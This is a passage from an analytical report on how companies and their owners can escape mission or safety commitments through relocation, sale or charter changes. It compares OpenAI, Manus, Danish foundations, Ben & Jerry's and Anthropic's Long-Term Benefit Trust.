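To weaken California's claim to supervise it, the nonprofit would have to move its offices, bank accounts and programmes out of the state. Its largest asset, its stock in OpenAI Group, has no physical location, though Delaware law generally treats stock in a Delaware company as being in Delaware. After the move, the memorandum would still bind the nonprofit, and so would its duty to use its assets for its charitable purpose, because that duty doesn't depend on where it has an office.

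### OpenAI's reported talk of leaving California

In September 2025, while California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, was reviewing OpenAI's restructuring, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that executives had discussed leaving the state if regulators blocked the plan. The Decoder's *OpenAI leaders have discussed leaving California, according to the Wall Street Journal* puts the funding at stake at $19 billion. OpenAI said it had "no plans to leave", according to Hoodline's *OpenAI Denies WSJ Claim Executives Weighed California Exit Amid Regulatory Heat* (2025).

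Relocating OpenAI would have been a weak legal escape because neither attorney general's authority over the charity depended on where the for-profit company had its headquarters. The company would also have had to persuade hundreds of researchers to leave San Francisco, where rival labs would gladly have hired them.

The idea of leaving California made more sense as a bargaining position, because the state would have lost jobs and tax revenue even if its attorney general had kept all his powers. The memorandum's introduction mentions thousands of jobs and more than $1 billion a year in economic benefits to the state. It also records OpenAI's plans to hire more Californians and expand its offices, which have nothing to do with protecting charitable assets. The California Department of Justice announced OpenAI's concessions on safety and charitable assets along with the company's promise to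 stay in the state. OpenAI had said a month earlier that it had no plans to leave, so it gave up little by promising to stay.

None of this proves that Bonta accepted weaker safety terms to keep OpenAI in California. Altman wrote after the deal that he had told Bonta that OpenAI would not threaten to leave if the state sued. But a company doesn't need to make an explicit threat once a newspaper has reported that its executives are discussing leaving. An attorney general who wants to protect a charity's mission also answers to voters who care about jobs, and a large employer can use that conflict without relocating.

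### Manus and the limits of moving abroad

A company that moves abroad can fail to shed its duties because the old country still has power over the people and technology involved. Manus makes an AI agent, software that carries out multi-step tasks such as booking a trip or sorting job applications. Its parent company, Butterfly Effect, began in Beijing in 2022. After the American investment firm Benchmark led a $75 million funding round in 2025, Manus closed its Chinese offices, laid off staff and moved to Singapore, where its parent reincorporated. China Money Network's *China Blocks Meta-Manus Deal Amid Tightened Investment Rules* (2026) presents the move as a way around US restrictions on investing in Chinese AI companies.

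Meta announced on 29 December 2025 that it was buying Manus, reportedly for about $2 billion, and the deal closed early in 2026. Chinese regulators began reviewing it in January and in March barred two of Manus's co-founders from leaving the country, according to The Decoder's *China blocks Meta's $2 billion acquisition of AI startup Manus*. On 27 April China's main economic planning agency ordered the companies to undo the deal.

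The agency relied on China's security review of foreign investment but didn't publish detailed reasons. IBTimes UK's *How China Stopped Meta's $2B+ Manus AI Deal* says China claimed authority because Chinese teams had built the technology in China, and that developers still worked in Beijing and Wuhan at the time of the sale. Other accounts say Manus had closed its Chinese offices, or had kept only core technical staff. If most of the engineers were still in China, Manus had mainly moved its registration. If they had left, China was claiming power over technology because of where it was first built.

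The companies undid the deal, although someone familiar with the agency's thinking had told the *Financial Times* that a completed deal was hard to undo and that the order was more of a warning. Caixin's *Manus恢复独立公司运营 腾讯等原股东向Meta购回Manus* (2026) reported in August that Manus's original investors, including the Chinese technology company Tencent, had bought it back from Meta. Manus announced on 1 September that it was independent again, according to *AI agent Manus formally resumes independent operations* in Global Times, a Chinese state-affiliated outlet. By late September it was hiring a team to build products for China, and *Manus returns to China's AI agent race with US$500 million reset* (Yu, 2026) describes its return to that market.

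By September, China had got the sale of Manus to Meta reversed, even though Manus was a Singaporean company. It is unclear whether Manus will remain one. In June it was considering becoming a joint venture incorporated in China, according to The Business Times' *Manus original investors plan to buy back AI firm from Meta* (2026). A September report from the news agency AFP, published by Boursorama as *La start-up d'IA Manus annonce reprendre ses activités de manière indépendante*, still described it as based in Singapore.

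China was protecting its technology, not enforcing a safety promise, so the case doesn't show that a government would pursue a lab that moved abroad to avoid one. It does show what measures a determined government can use, including travel bans that few democracies would impose in a commercial dispute. The United States would more likely use export controls. In January 2025 the US Commerce Department issued a rule requiring licences to send the weights of the most advanced closed models to many countries, but in May it announced that it would rescind the rule. A similar rule could stop Lab X from taking its model abroad even if no safety promise covered relocation.

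### Which duties survive a move

The effect of a move depends on what makes the duty binding:

| Duty | Company reincorporates in another US state | Company moves its headquarters | Company leaves the market |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directors' duties and stockholders' right to sue | The new state's law governs later conduct | No change | No change |
| Special voting rights, such as Class N stock | Continue if the new charter keeps them | No change | No change |
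| Contracts and debts | Continue, since a converted company normally remains the same legal person | Continue | Continue, unless the contract provides otherwise |
| A controlling charity's duty to its purpose | Continues | Continues | Continues |
| AI safety statutes | No change | Little change while the company still sells there | Mostly lapse for later models, if development there also stops |
| A voluntary safety framework | The text stays, with no new way to enforce it | No change | No change |

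To shed most of the legal duties in the table, a lab would have to reincorporate, move its staff and give up some of the richest markets in the world. A company that depends on selling access to its models would lose far more than it gained by doing this. A lab that kept its best model to itself, for example to trade shares or to develop the next model, would lose much less because it would have few customers.

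## Which ownership structures resist being undone?

If a company's owners can rewrite its purpose, they can escape it without moving the company abroad. A mission lock is an ownership or charter arrangement meant to prevent this. The locks that have lasted longest either leave nobody in charge who would profit from breaking them, or require the consent of an outsider who can refuse. Ben & Jerry's, the American ice cream maker, was owned by another company and relied instead on a contract protecting its independent directors, all of whom were gone by January 2026.

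Four questions help in comparing how well ownership structures resist being undone: who can amend them, whether assets can be moved out of them, who can enforce them, and what happens when somebody wants to sell the company.

### Foundation ownership in Denmark

The Novo Nordisk Foundation controls Novo Nordisk, the publicly traded Danish maker of the weight-loss drug Wegovy. It holds a little over a quarter of the shares but about three-quarters of the votes, because each of its special shares carries ten times the votes of a listed share. *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry’s Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026) describes the foundation's purposes as giving the company a stable basis and supporting medical research, hospital research on diabetes, and scientific and humanitarian causes.

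The foundation has no owners, and its founders cannot take its assets back. The Danish Business Authority, a state agency, supervises the foundation, must approve changes to its articles, and can dismiss board members who neglect their duties. The articles forbid the foundation to sell its special shares, so a buyer would need both the board and the agency to agree to change them.

The Novo Nordisk Foundation uses its power over the company. In October 2025, after Novo Nordisk had lost ground to its American rival Eli Lilly, the foundation wanted to replace more directors than the company's chairman would accept. He and six other directors left, and the foundation's chair took over as chairman. The dispute was about how to run the business better, not about giving up profit.

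### Do foundation-owned companies last longer?

Steen Thomsen of Copenhagen Business School and colleagues compared Danish foundation-owned companies with other Danish companies in *Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners* (2018). The foundation-owned companies changed owners and managers less often, borrowed less and survived longer. The figure advocates usually quote from this research is that about 60% of foundation-owned companies were still in business after 40 years, compared with about 10% of the others.

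Part of that gap is probably a selection effect. Founders tend to give a company to a foundation late in life, when it has already succeeded. Suppose that 25% of ordinary companies survive for 20 years and 10% survive for 40. A company that has reached 20 has a 40% chance of reaching 40. If founders handed over only 20-year-old companies, and researchers counted from the company's founding, 40% of foundation-owned companies would last 40 years even if the foundations had no effect. Researchers can allow for size and industry, but a founder also knows things about a company's prospects that aren't in any register.

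Survival is also an imperfect measure of a mission lock, since a company can last a century while abandoning its original promises. The Danish figures are better evidence that an owner with no shareholders of its own need not ruin a business than that it will protect the business's mission.

An earlier paper by Henry Hansmann and Thomsen, *Managerial Distance and Virtual Ownership* (2013), is more useful on how to design foundation ownership. It studied 113 foundation-owned Danish companies from 2003 to 2008 and found that they did better where the foundation's board kept more distance from the company's management. This is a correlation in a small sample, but it gives some reason to doubt that overlapping boards like OpenAI's are a good design.

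### Separating votes from profits

At Bosch, the German engineering group, a charitable foundation holds about 94% of the equity but has no control rights. A separate trust holds 93% of the votes, and the founder's descendants hold the other 7%. The trustees could accept an offer to buy Bosch, but they would gain nothing by selling. Almost all of the money would go to the foundation, which might want it but couldn't vote for the sale.

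Enforcement is weaker than in Denmark because no state agency has to approve what the Bosch trustees do. The arrangement therefore depends heavily on the trustees to keep choosing successors who believe in it.

The clothing company Patagonia copied the split in 2022. Its founder, Yvon Chouinard, and his family gave all the voting shares to a purpose trust and all the non-voting shares, about 98% of the total, to a nonprofit that spends the dividends on environmental causes. As with any purpose trust, enforcement depends on whoever the trust's terms appoint. The family still guides the trust, the nonprofit and the company, as Fried and Reiter note, so nobody yet knows how the structure would work without them.

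Neither company has outside investors who expect a return. An AI developer that needs tens of billions of dollars from such investors can copy the split of votes, but it can't promise nearly all of the profits to charity.

### The golden share

Steward ownership covers structures in which people active in a business hold the votes and the profits serve the business's purpose. Some steward-owned companies protect the structure with a golden share, a tiny stake that carries a veto over a few specified decisions.

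Ecosia, a Berlin search engine that spends its profits on planting trees, adopted such a structure in 2018 by giving a 1% stake to the Purpose Foundation, which promotes steward ownership. The foundation can't run Ecosia, but it can block a sale of the company or a change to the rules that keep profits inside it, and it receives nothing for approving either.

A golden share costs little and lets managers run the company, but its veto covers only the actions it lists. A veto over the sale of the company, for example, may not stop managers from permanently licensing its technology to someone else. The holder also has to notice a move in time to object.

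### The British asset lock

In 2004, Britain's Parliament created the community interest company (CIC), a limited company that must benefit a community and is bound by a statutory asset lock. A CIC can pay its shareholders no more than 35% of its distributable profits. It must get full market value for its assets unless they go to another asset-locked body or directly benefit the community. It can become a charity but not an ordinary company. If it closes, it pays its debts and returns shareholders' capital, and the rest goes to another asset-locked body. A government-appointed regulator can remove its directors or sue in its name.

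ECT Recycling, which collected household waste for local councils, was one of the first large CICs. Its parent, a community transport group in London, sold it to May Gurney, a commercial contractor, in 2008. The construction company Kier then bought May Gurney in 2013. The business remained a CIC under both owners, first as May Gurney Recycling CIC and then as Kier MG CIC. The asset lock survived both sales but did not keep the business with owners who shared the original group's aims.

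| Structure | Who can amend it | Can assets leave? | Who enforces it | What happens on a sale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Danish foundation (Novo Nordisk) | The foundation's board, with the state agency's approval | Yes, as grants for the foundation's purposes | The state agency | The foundation may not sell its special shares |
| Votes split from profits (Bosch) | The trustees and other shareholders | Yes, as dividends, nearly all to charity | Mostly the trustees themselves | The trustees decide but gain nothing |
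| Golden share (Ecosia) | The stewards, if the veto-holder agrees | Profits must serve the purpose | The veto-holder | The veto-holder can block it |
| Community interest company (Kier MG) | Its members, within the statute | Only at full value or for the community, apart from capped dividends | A regulator | Control passes to the buyer; the asset lock stays |
| Purpose trust (Patagonia) | Depends on the trust's terms | Yes, as dividends to a nonprofit | Whoever the terms appoint | The trustees decide; the nonprofit gets nearly all the money |

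### Health insurers that kept the value and lost control

When nonprofit health insurers became for-profit companies in the 1990s, American officials protected the charitable assets but did not keep the insurers under nonprofit control. Blue Cross of California moved its business into a subsidiary, WellPoint, and at first argued that it owed the public nothing because the nonprofit parent still existed. State officials disagreed, and Blue Cross eventually had to fund two foundations, the California Endowment and the California HealthCare Foundation, which still make grants.

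Neither foundation ran the insurer. The HealthCare Foundation began with a large block of WellPoint's stock, but voting restrictions kept it from controlling the company, and it sold the shares over time. WellPoint later bought other insurers that had converted from nonprofit status.

This protected the charitable money well but did nothing to keep the insurer to its mission, since the new owners could run it however they liked within the law. An AI developer's nonprofit that accepted the same arrangement could fund a great deal of safety research but could not stop the company from releasing a dangerous model.

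Officials could also refuse a conversion, as Maryland's insurance commissioner did in 2003 when he blocked the nonprofit insurer CareFirst from becoming a for-profit company and selling itself to WellPoint for $1.37 billion. He found that the deal was not in the public interest, and criticised the directors' handling of the price and the bonuses planned for executives. CareFirst is still a nonprofit. The commissioner could block the deal because the law required his approval before the sale, so he did not have to unwind a completed one.

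### The agreement between Ben & Jerry's and Unilever

Ben Cohen and Jerry Greenfield founded Ben & Jerry's in Vermont in 1978 and used it to promote progressive causes. By 1999 its share price had fallen nearly 50% from its peak, and in 2000 the consumer goods group Unilever bought it for $326 million.

People often say that the law forced the directors to accept the highest bid. But Vermont's statute let the directors of a listed company weigh the interests of employees and the community, and even the benefits of staying independent. (Delaware now gives the directors of a public benefit corporation similar freedom. Fenwick's *Delaware Court of Chancery Exempts PBC Directors from Revlon Duties* (2026) describes a ruling that they need not seek only the best price in a sale. They may still take it, of course.)

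Unilever agreed to an unusual division of power, which Fried and Reiter set out from the original documents:

- Unilever owned all the shares, appointed the chief executive and controlled finance and operations, along with everything that the agreement did not give to the board.
- The board had 11 seats. Unilever filled two, and nine "Class I" directors chose their own successors.
- The board had "primary responsibility" for the company's social mission and for the essential integrity of its brand. It could stop the chief executive from licensing or using the trademark in ways that a majority reasonably found inconsistent with the brand.
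- Unilever promised not to prevent the board from fulfilling its duties. The parties also agreed that a breach would cause irreparable harm and entitle Ben & Jerry's to an injunction.

For about 20 years the two sides mostly kept their disputes private. The board has said it stopped Unilever from closing a factory in Waterbury, Vermont, in 2008, so the arrangement seems to have affected more than flavours and slogans.

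### The 2021 decision on Israel

Avi Zinger, an Israeli businessman, had made and sold Ben & Jerry's ice cream under licence since the late 1980s, including in Israeli settlements in the West Bank. The company's board, chaired by Anuradha Mittal, wanted the settlement sales to stop. In July 2021 the company announced that it would not renew Zinger's licence when it expired at the end of 2022.

The announcement also said that Ben & Jerry's would stay in Israel "through a different arrangement". The chief executive, whom Unilever had appointed, added that sentence against the board's wishes. The board told NBC that it had not agreed, and accused Unilever of breaching the acquisition agreement. The agreement had made the board custodian of the brand's image, but the staff who ran the website still reported to the chief executive. Unilever interpreted the board's role narrowly, so that responsibility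 for the mission did not include control over what the company said.

Several American states sold their Unilever holdings under laws against boycotting Israel, Zinger sued, and Israel's competition authority opened an investigation. In June 2022 Unilever settled with Zinger by permanently giving him the whole business in Israel and the settlements, including the Hebrew and Arabic versions of the brand but not the English trademarks.

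This was a transfer to another company, the same exit Lab X used when it handed its model to Lab Y. The agreement covered a chief executive licensing the brand to the wrong partner, but it did not clearly cover an owner permanently selling part of the business to someone the board could not reach. The board could still argue that Unilever had broken its promise not to prevent the board from fulfilling its duties. It sued in July 2022, but a federal judge refused an injunction the next month because the board had not shown irreparable harm, even though the agreement said a breach would cause such harm. The parties settled that December, and no court decided whether the sale had broken the agreement.

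Fried and Reiter think the board exceeded its powers, because the company's historical mission concerned sustainability, philanthropy and farming, and its articles call the mission "nonpartisan". That reading is a little selective, since the same article, which they quote in a footnote, commits the company to eliminating injustices in "international communities". The founders apparently wanted a mission that could grow, but this meant each side could cite the text in support of its own position.

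### The spin-off and the disappearance of the board

The settlement led to new disputes. Unilever had promised $5 million for human rights groups that Mittal would choose, subject to Unilever's consent, which it could not unreasonably withhold. Unilever rejected her first choices, and an arbitrator found the refusal reasonable. In November 2024 the board sued again, saying that Unilever had blocked payments and suppressed its statements on Gaza. It later added a claim that Unilever had suppressed a statement on Donald Trump. In June 2025 Unilever stopped funding the Ben & Jerry's Foundation, the company's charity, after a dispute over an audit. The 2000 agreement had guaranteed the company's charitable giving for only ten years, so the charity's funding since 2010 had depended largely on custom.

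Unilever then separated its ice cream brands into The Magnum Ice Cream Company, which listed in December 2025. Marrow reports in *Ben & Jerry’s Foundation joins lawsuit challenging The Magnum Ice Cream Company* that Unilever kept 19.9%. The spin-off protects Unilever's other brands from whatever the Ben & Jerry's board does next, which Fried and Reiter suspect was part of its purpose. No known term of the 2000 agreement gave the board a say in who would own Ben & Jerry's next.

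As the spin-off went through, Magnum, the new owner, amended Ben & Jerry's bylaws to limit directors to nine years, counting years already served. That ended the terms of Mittal and two others. The remaining independent directors left on 1 January 2026 after declining to certify Magnum's code of conduct, according to CFO Brew's *Magnum Ice Cream trims Ben & Jerry’s board*. Only the chief executive and a director appointed by Unilever remained. Magnum said it would appoint a new chair, who would choose the other independent directors.

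Under the merger agreement, the parent "shall not" remove a Class I director unless a majority of the independent directors ask for it in writing, according to a court filing on the Ben & Jerry's Foundation's site (*Refutation of Allegations Against A Mittal and Foundation*, 2026). Magnum's actions avoid that clause only if making a director ineligible is different from removing her. "Remove" is the trigger term here, and avoiding it is much like calling a public release a preview. The drafters protected the directors against dismissal but apparently forgot that the owner could change the qualifications for the job. Magnum told Marrow that the changes were "wholly aligned with the merger agreement". It has also accused Mittal of serious misconduct, which she denies. Mittal sued Unilever for defamation in March 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *Former Ben & Jerry's Chair Sues Unilever for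 Defamation* (2026).

The composition of Ben & Jerry's board was a promise in a contract, and it lasted less than a month once a new owner was willing to test the wording. Only months earlier, *Preserving Social Mission in Corporate Demergers* (van den Hoek, 2025) had compared Ben & Jerry's with OpenAI and the listings site Craigslist and concluded that formal control of a board had proved "surprisingly resilient", far more so than promises in contracts. That was a fair conclusion in spring 2025, when the board still looked like the strongest part of the deal.

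### Who can sue for Ben & Jerry's

On 21 August 2026 Judge Kevin Castel dismissed seven of the ten counts in the Ben & Jerry's lawsuit and trimmed another (Mishra, *Magnum welcomes pruning of Ben & Jerry’s lawsuit*, 2026). He ruled that the "plain meaning" of the merger agreement gave neither the Class I directors nor the Ben & Jerry's Foundation a right to sue on the company's behalf (Insurance Journal, *Judge Narrows Ben & Jerry’s Suit Accusing Unilever of Silencing Social Activism*, 2026). Disputes over payments and the board's governance continue, with Magnum as the principal defendant (DairyReporter, *Judge dismisses most of Ben & Jerry’s claims against Unilever*, 2026).

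The most important gap in the agreement may be that it gave the right to an injunction to Ben & Jerry's as a company, rather than to its independent directors. In 2022 those directors had a majority on the board and could vote to sue in the company's name. Once they had gone, Magnum's choices determined who would decide whether Ben & Jerry's sued Magnum. Spinning off the company did not free the new parent from the agreement, since Magnum now has to defend the case, but the agreement offers little protection if only the owner's appointees can enforce it.

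Ben & Jerry's appointed three new independent directors in August, with backgrounds in areas such as civil rights and free speech (Mirza, 2026, *Ben & Jerry’s adds three board members to boost social mission*). Mint's *Ben & Jerry's founders explore deal to separate ice cream brand* reports that the board had five members by late October, but a corrected Reuters text (*Les fondateurs de Ben & Jerry's envisageraient une opération visant à séparer*) gives five as the number of independent members only.

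Cohen says that Magnum has silenced the brand. The company answers that it has recently campaigned on immigration enforcement and voting rights, and promoted a flavour with the slogan "Fudge Fascism" (Food Processing, *While Ben Cohen Continues To Fight, Ben & Jerry’s Shows its New*, 2026). The brand clearly still campaigns, but it now depends on its owner's permission, which the 2000 agreement was supposed to prevent. Cohen and Greenfield want to move the brand into employee ownership, but Magnum says it is not for sale.

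### Fried and Reiter's case for a way to remove guardians

Fried and Reiter draw nearly the opposite lesson from Ben & Jerry's. They think that its independent directors had too much protection. (Fried discloses that he was an expert witness in an arbitration connected to one of the disputes he discusses.) Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Some companies take investors' money and then let "guardians" decide how much profit to give up for a social mission.
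2. These guardians choose their own successors, and investors can't replace them, so they answer to nobody.
3. A social mission is open-ended. Unlike profit, nobody can measure it well enough to reward guardians for achieving it.
4. With neither accountability nor incentives, guardians may do too little, as most critics fear, but they may also do too much.
5. When they do too much, they can harm investors and also bring about the opposite of what they wanted. At Ben & Jerry's, the directors tried to end sales in the settlements, and Zinger now owns the right to sell there for good. At OpenAI, the directors dismissed Sam Altman partly over safety, and he returned while several safety-minded researchers eventually left.
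6. Investors should therefore have a "kill switch", a power to remove guardians by a large majority, as at Anthropic.

They expect any company that appoints guardians in future to include one (Fried and Reiter).

The fourth premise is the most valuable because most writing on AI governance focuses on weak guardians, and a board that misjudges its own power can also leave its cause worse off. The evidence for the fifth premise is more mixed. Unilever's shares lost almost $10 billion in value soon after the 2021 announcement, but the company had published disappointing results in the same week. Its chief executive later announced his departure, but by then he had also failed in a widely criticised bid for drug maker GSK's consumer health business.

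Other parties also helped defeat the guardians' mission. Unilever sold the Ben & Jerry's business in Israel over the board's objection, and OpenAI's directors lost because the staff threatened to leave. In both cases somebody else held a power that the guardians needed, which could equally mean that the locks were too weak. A kill switch would not have helped the mission at Ben & Jerry's. Unilever could have used it in 2021 to dismiss the board and renew Zinger's licence, which would have kept the ice cream on sale in the settlements and benefited only the investors.

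### Testing the argument on other companies

Fried and Reiter count three companies with guardians of this kind: Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI and Anthropic. Two of these arrangements had a crisis, one of them after working for two decades. It would be hard to estimate a failure rate from three cases.

The number is small partly because the definition of the group excludes companies with no outside investors, such as Bosch and Patagonia. It also excludes Novo Nordisk, because the company's foundation needs its profits to pay for grants, so its guardians and investors mostly want the same thing. It excludes the American chocolate maker Hershey, whose controlling trust supports a school, for the same reason.

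The Danish companies show that investors will buy shares in a company whose guardians they can't remove. They don't prove that guardians can safely overrule investors on a question like whether to give up the company's best product. A foundation that lives on dividends will seldom ask for that, but the guardians of an AI developer might have to.

Another difference is that Danish guardians answer to a public agency. Fried and Reiter discuss accountability mainly as accountability to investors, and doubt that state attorneys general have the will or the resources to hold guardians accountable. Since Danish foundations have both a profitable mission and a public supervisor, we can't tell from their record which of the two prevents conflict.

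Public supervision can also fail. In 2002 the trustees who controlled Hershey tried to sell the company so that the children's school their trust funded would not depend on one business. After protests over local jobs, Pennsylvania's attorney general, who was running for governor, went to court and stopped the sale. In a 2008 study, Jonathan Klick and Robert Sitkoff estimated that keeping the trust in control had cost Hershey's shareholders about $2.7 billion, including more than $800 million for the trust itself. The attorney general had protected the town, arguably at the expense of the children the trust was meant to serve.

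### Is a removable guardian still a lock?

The obvious objection to Fried and Reiter is that a guardian does not bind investors who can dismiss it. People appoint guardians because they expect investors to want something dangerous at some point, and that is when investors would try to dismiss the guardian.

Fried and Reiter answer that a large majority of investors is unlikely to remove guardians when humanity really is at risk, and that any who were tempted would fear public anger or government intervention. They expect investors to act mainly against guardians who are being unreasonable. That is plausible when everyone can see the danger. The case is harder when the guardians think a model is dangerous, the investors think it is safe, and billions of dollars depend on who is right. The investors would then see the guardians as unreasonable, perhaps sincerely.

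A kill switch can also work without anyone using it. Guardians who expect to be dismissed may give way in private, and the public would never learn of the disagreement. Fried and Reiter accept that a switch makes guardians more likely to do too little. They are right that it protects investors, who may refuse to fund a company without one. But it weakens the public's protection, because guardians who can be dismissed may be able to delay a change but not prevent it.

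Companies could make guardians removable without letting investors remove them. Investors could bring a complaint, and a court or public supervisor could dismiss a guardian who had acted recklessly or ignored the mission, much as the Danish agency can dismiss a foundation's board members. Who chooses the replacement matters just as much. At Ben & Jerry's, the owner, Magnum, ended the old directors' terms and then took control of choosing the chair who would pick their successors. If an outside body had appointed the chair, Magnum could still have removed Mittal but would not have controlled who came next.

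## Who can override Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust?

Anthropic's founders and employees can overrule the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) if they act together, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus that Anthropic published in October 2026, a few weeks before it listed its shares. The trust's original design let a large enough majority of stockholders overrule it, and Fried and Reiter present that design as a model of guardians whom investors can remove. Since the listing, though, the removal power seems to belong mainly to the people who run and staff the company.

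### The 2023 design

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation (PBC), but even at a PBC, normally only stockholders can elect, remove or sue the directors. Anthropic argued in 2023 that this pushes directors towards stockholders' financial interests, while the public, which would suffer much of the harm from a dangerous model, cannot bargain with the company. It therefore set out to create "a different kind of stockholder".

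The Long-Term Benefit Trust is a purpose trust under Delaware law, run by five trustees with no financial interest in Anthropic. It shares the company's purpose of developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. It holds a special class of shares, Class T, that lets it elect and remove some of Anthropic's directors. The trustees' job was to make sure, for example, that the company's leaders had reason to test future models carefully for catastrophic risks instead of putting speed to market first. Anthropic did not expect the trustees to intervene in everyday business.

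The trust gained the power to elect directors in stages. Morley, Berger and Simmerman, who were Anthropic's outside lawyers on the project, explain in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* that it would first elect one of five directors, then two, then three. According to *Anthropic's certificate of incorporation*, a 2024 post from AI Lab Watch, the last stage would begin on 24 May 2027 or eight months after the board determined that the company had raised $6 billion, whichever came first. The fundraising condition was met first, and the last stage began in November 2024. The board has since grown to seven seats, and the trust fills four of them.

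Anthropic chose the first trustees. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their successors after consulting the company's directors and chief executive. They can ask Anthropic for any information they reasonably need, but the company may refuse in order to protect customers' secrets or avoid a clearly unreasonable burden.

### Three ways to change the trust

Morley and his co-authors describe three routes for changing the trust or its rights in any important way:

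1. The trustees and the stockholders agree.
2. The trustees and the directors agree. This route was open only until the trust could elect most of the board, after which the trustees would largely have been negotiating with their own appointees.
3. A supermajority of stockholders agrees, whether or not the trustees do.

Anthropic called the third route a "failsafe" for an experimental structure. The required supermajority rises over time because the company expected to learn from experience and have less need to change the design as the stakes grew.

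*Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, an entry on Longterm Wiki, which compiles facts about AI organisations, puts the threshold for overriding the trust at 75% of the voting power until November 2025, excluding Class T and non-voting preferred stock, and at 85% after that. In both periods, the alternative was to hold separate votes by particular groups. The later version of this alternative included a vote of 75% of the founders' voting common stock. So the founders had a special role in overriding the trust well before 2026, and investors who wanted to override it without them needed the support of nearly everyone else.

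These thresholds come from Anthropic's charter, its certificate of incorporation. The AI Lab Watch post found that changing the trust's rights in the charter also required approval from 75% of the board. On a five-member board, that meant four directors, including at least two of the trust's three.

The charter alone makes the trust look even safer than that. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026), examines the version in force just before the listing and finds nothing in it that lets other stockholders override the trust. Converting Class T into ordinary shares required the trust's consent and supermajorities of several classes. AI Lab Watch had noticed much the same thing in 2024 and thought it must have misread the document. But the lawyers who designed the structure say that stockholders can act without the trustees, so the override mechanism is probably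 in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published by early October 2026.

### Who can enforce the trust agreement

Anthropic can enforce the trust agreement, and so can groups of stockholders who have owned enough of the company for long enough, though the lawyers don't say how much or how long. An earlier post, *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, suggested that investors might use this clause to control the trustees. The 2024 post reports a more reassuring answer from an independent person, who said that such clauses are normal in Delaware and matter only if the trust breaks its own rules.

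That is probably right, since somebody has to be able to hold the trustees to the trust's terms. The holding period would also keep out a hedge fund that bought shares just to attack the trust. But the clause does little about trustees who are too passive. If they never objected to anything, the public would lose out, but only the company and its investors would have a clear right to complain. Unlike OpenAI's nonprofit, the trust is not normally overseen by an attorney general, because Delaware's purpose-trust statute is for non-charitable trusts.

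### What the 2026 prospectus changed

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October, sets out five classes of stock:

| Class | Who holds it | What it votes on | Financial rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and other investors | General matters, with one vote per share | Yes |
| F | Founder LLC, a company whose members are the seven founders | General matters, with 50.1% of all votes | None |
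| T | The trust | Electing and removing the directors who form a majority of the board | None |
| E | Employees other than the founders | "Certain limited matters" | None |
| N | Mainly business partners | Nothing, except where the law requires a vote | Same as Class A |

(Anthropic's Class N is unrelated to OpenAI's.)

Class F is a single share that keeps 50.1% of the votes however many new shares Anthropic issues. Whoever controls it also chooses who fills the three board seats that the trust doesn't fill. Each of the seven founders has one vote on how to use the share, so any four can direct it, as Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out.

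The founders need the employees' support to overrule the trust, according to Mowshowitz, but on this reading they don't need the trustees' consent. The employees presumably give their support through their Class E stock, which he says they receive almost entirely in proportion to the shares they have pledged to charity.

The founders' power will eventually end. If Founder LLC has fewer than three founders for 90 days in a row, a 450-day transition begins, after which Anthropic cancels Classes F and E without paying for them (International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*). Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic from then on. The directors will also start serving staggered three-year terms, with about a third of the seats up for election each year, so a hostile investor could not replace the whole board at once.

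Anthropic has also planned for the trust losing its stock. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026), a Reuters report on the filing, explains that if Class T passed to someone with no commitment to the mission, the directors would still have to follow the charter's provisions on public benefit. But the new holder would presumably gain the power to appoint most of the directors. If Class T lapsed altogether, those seats would presumably be filled by an ordinary stockholder vote, where the founders have 50.1%, giving them control of the whole board.

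Anthropic listed on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026 and raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The main terms had not changed since October. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reports that Class F shares still carried 50.1% of the vote and the trust elected four of the seven directors.

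### How few people could override the trust

At the offering price of $83 a share, Anthropic was worth about $1.1 trillion, which implies roughly 13 billion shares. The founders own about 1.7 billion of them, including some stock options, based on the holdings listed in Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. Each founder owns around 243 million. Four founders therefore own about 7% of the company but can direct a majority of the votes on general matters.

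Suppose those four want to end the trust's power to elect directors. They vote the Class F share in favour and turn to the employees. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose (the figures are invented) that 5,000 employees hold Class E stock, with one vote for every share they have pledged to charity:

- 100 early employees have pledged 2 million shares each, which gives them 200 million votes.
- The other 4,900 have pledged 20,000 shares each, which gives them 98 million votes.

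If a simple majority of Class E were enough, 75 of the early employees could supply it, with 150 million of the 298 million votes. Those 75 and the four founders could override five trustees, three founders, 4,925 other employees and every outside investor. If the rule required two-thirds, the early employees could still supply it, but only if all 100 agreed. Because votes follow pledged shares, a condition that sounds like the consent of the whole staff could mean the consent of a small group of early employees who became very rich.

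### Testing the trust against the exits

Anthropic's leaders could leave the trust in place and try to get around it through a merger, a move to another state or a change to the charter. Delaware law generally requires a company's board to approve any of these before stockholders vote, so the trust's main protection against them is its four directors, whom it can replace if they stop listening to it.

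**Sale or merger.** Nobody can force a sale on Anthropic. UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights* reports the prospectus's warning that the structure makes unwanted mergers and tender offers harder. If the founders wanted a sale, Class F shares could carry the stockholder vote, and only the board could stop it. The 2024 charter required Anthropic to give the trust five days' notice before transferring stock with half or more of the voting power. The trust might be able to replace a director in that time, but it would hardly have time to evaluate a trillion-dollar merger.

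Anthropic could move work outside the trust's control by transferring it to a joint venture, or to a new company that some of the founders owned themselves, because the trust elects directors only of Anthropic, PBC. Moving a model to a wholly owned subsidiary would make little difference, because the same board controls the subsidiary. The charter entitles the trust to notice of some actions that could materially affect the business, but this does not let the trust veto them, and a licence or a transfer of staff might not require notice.

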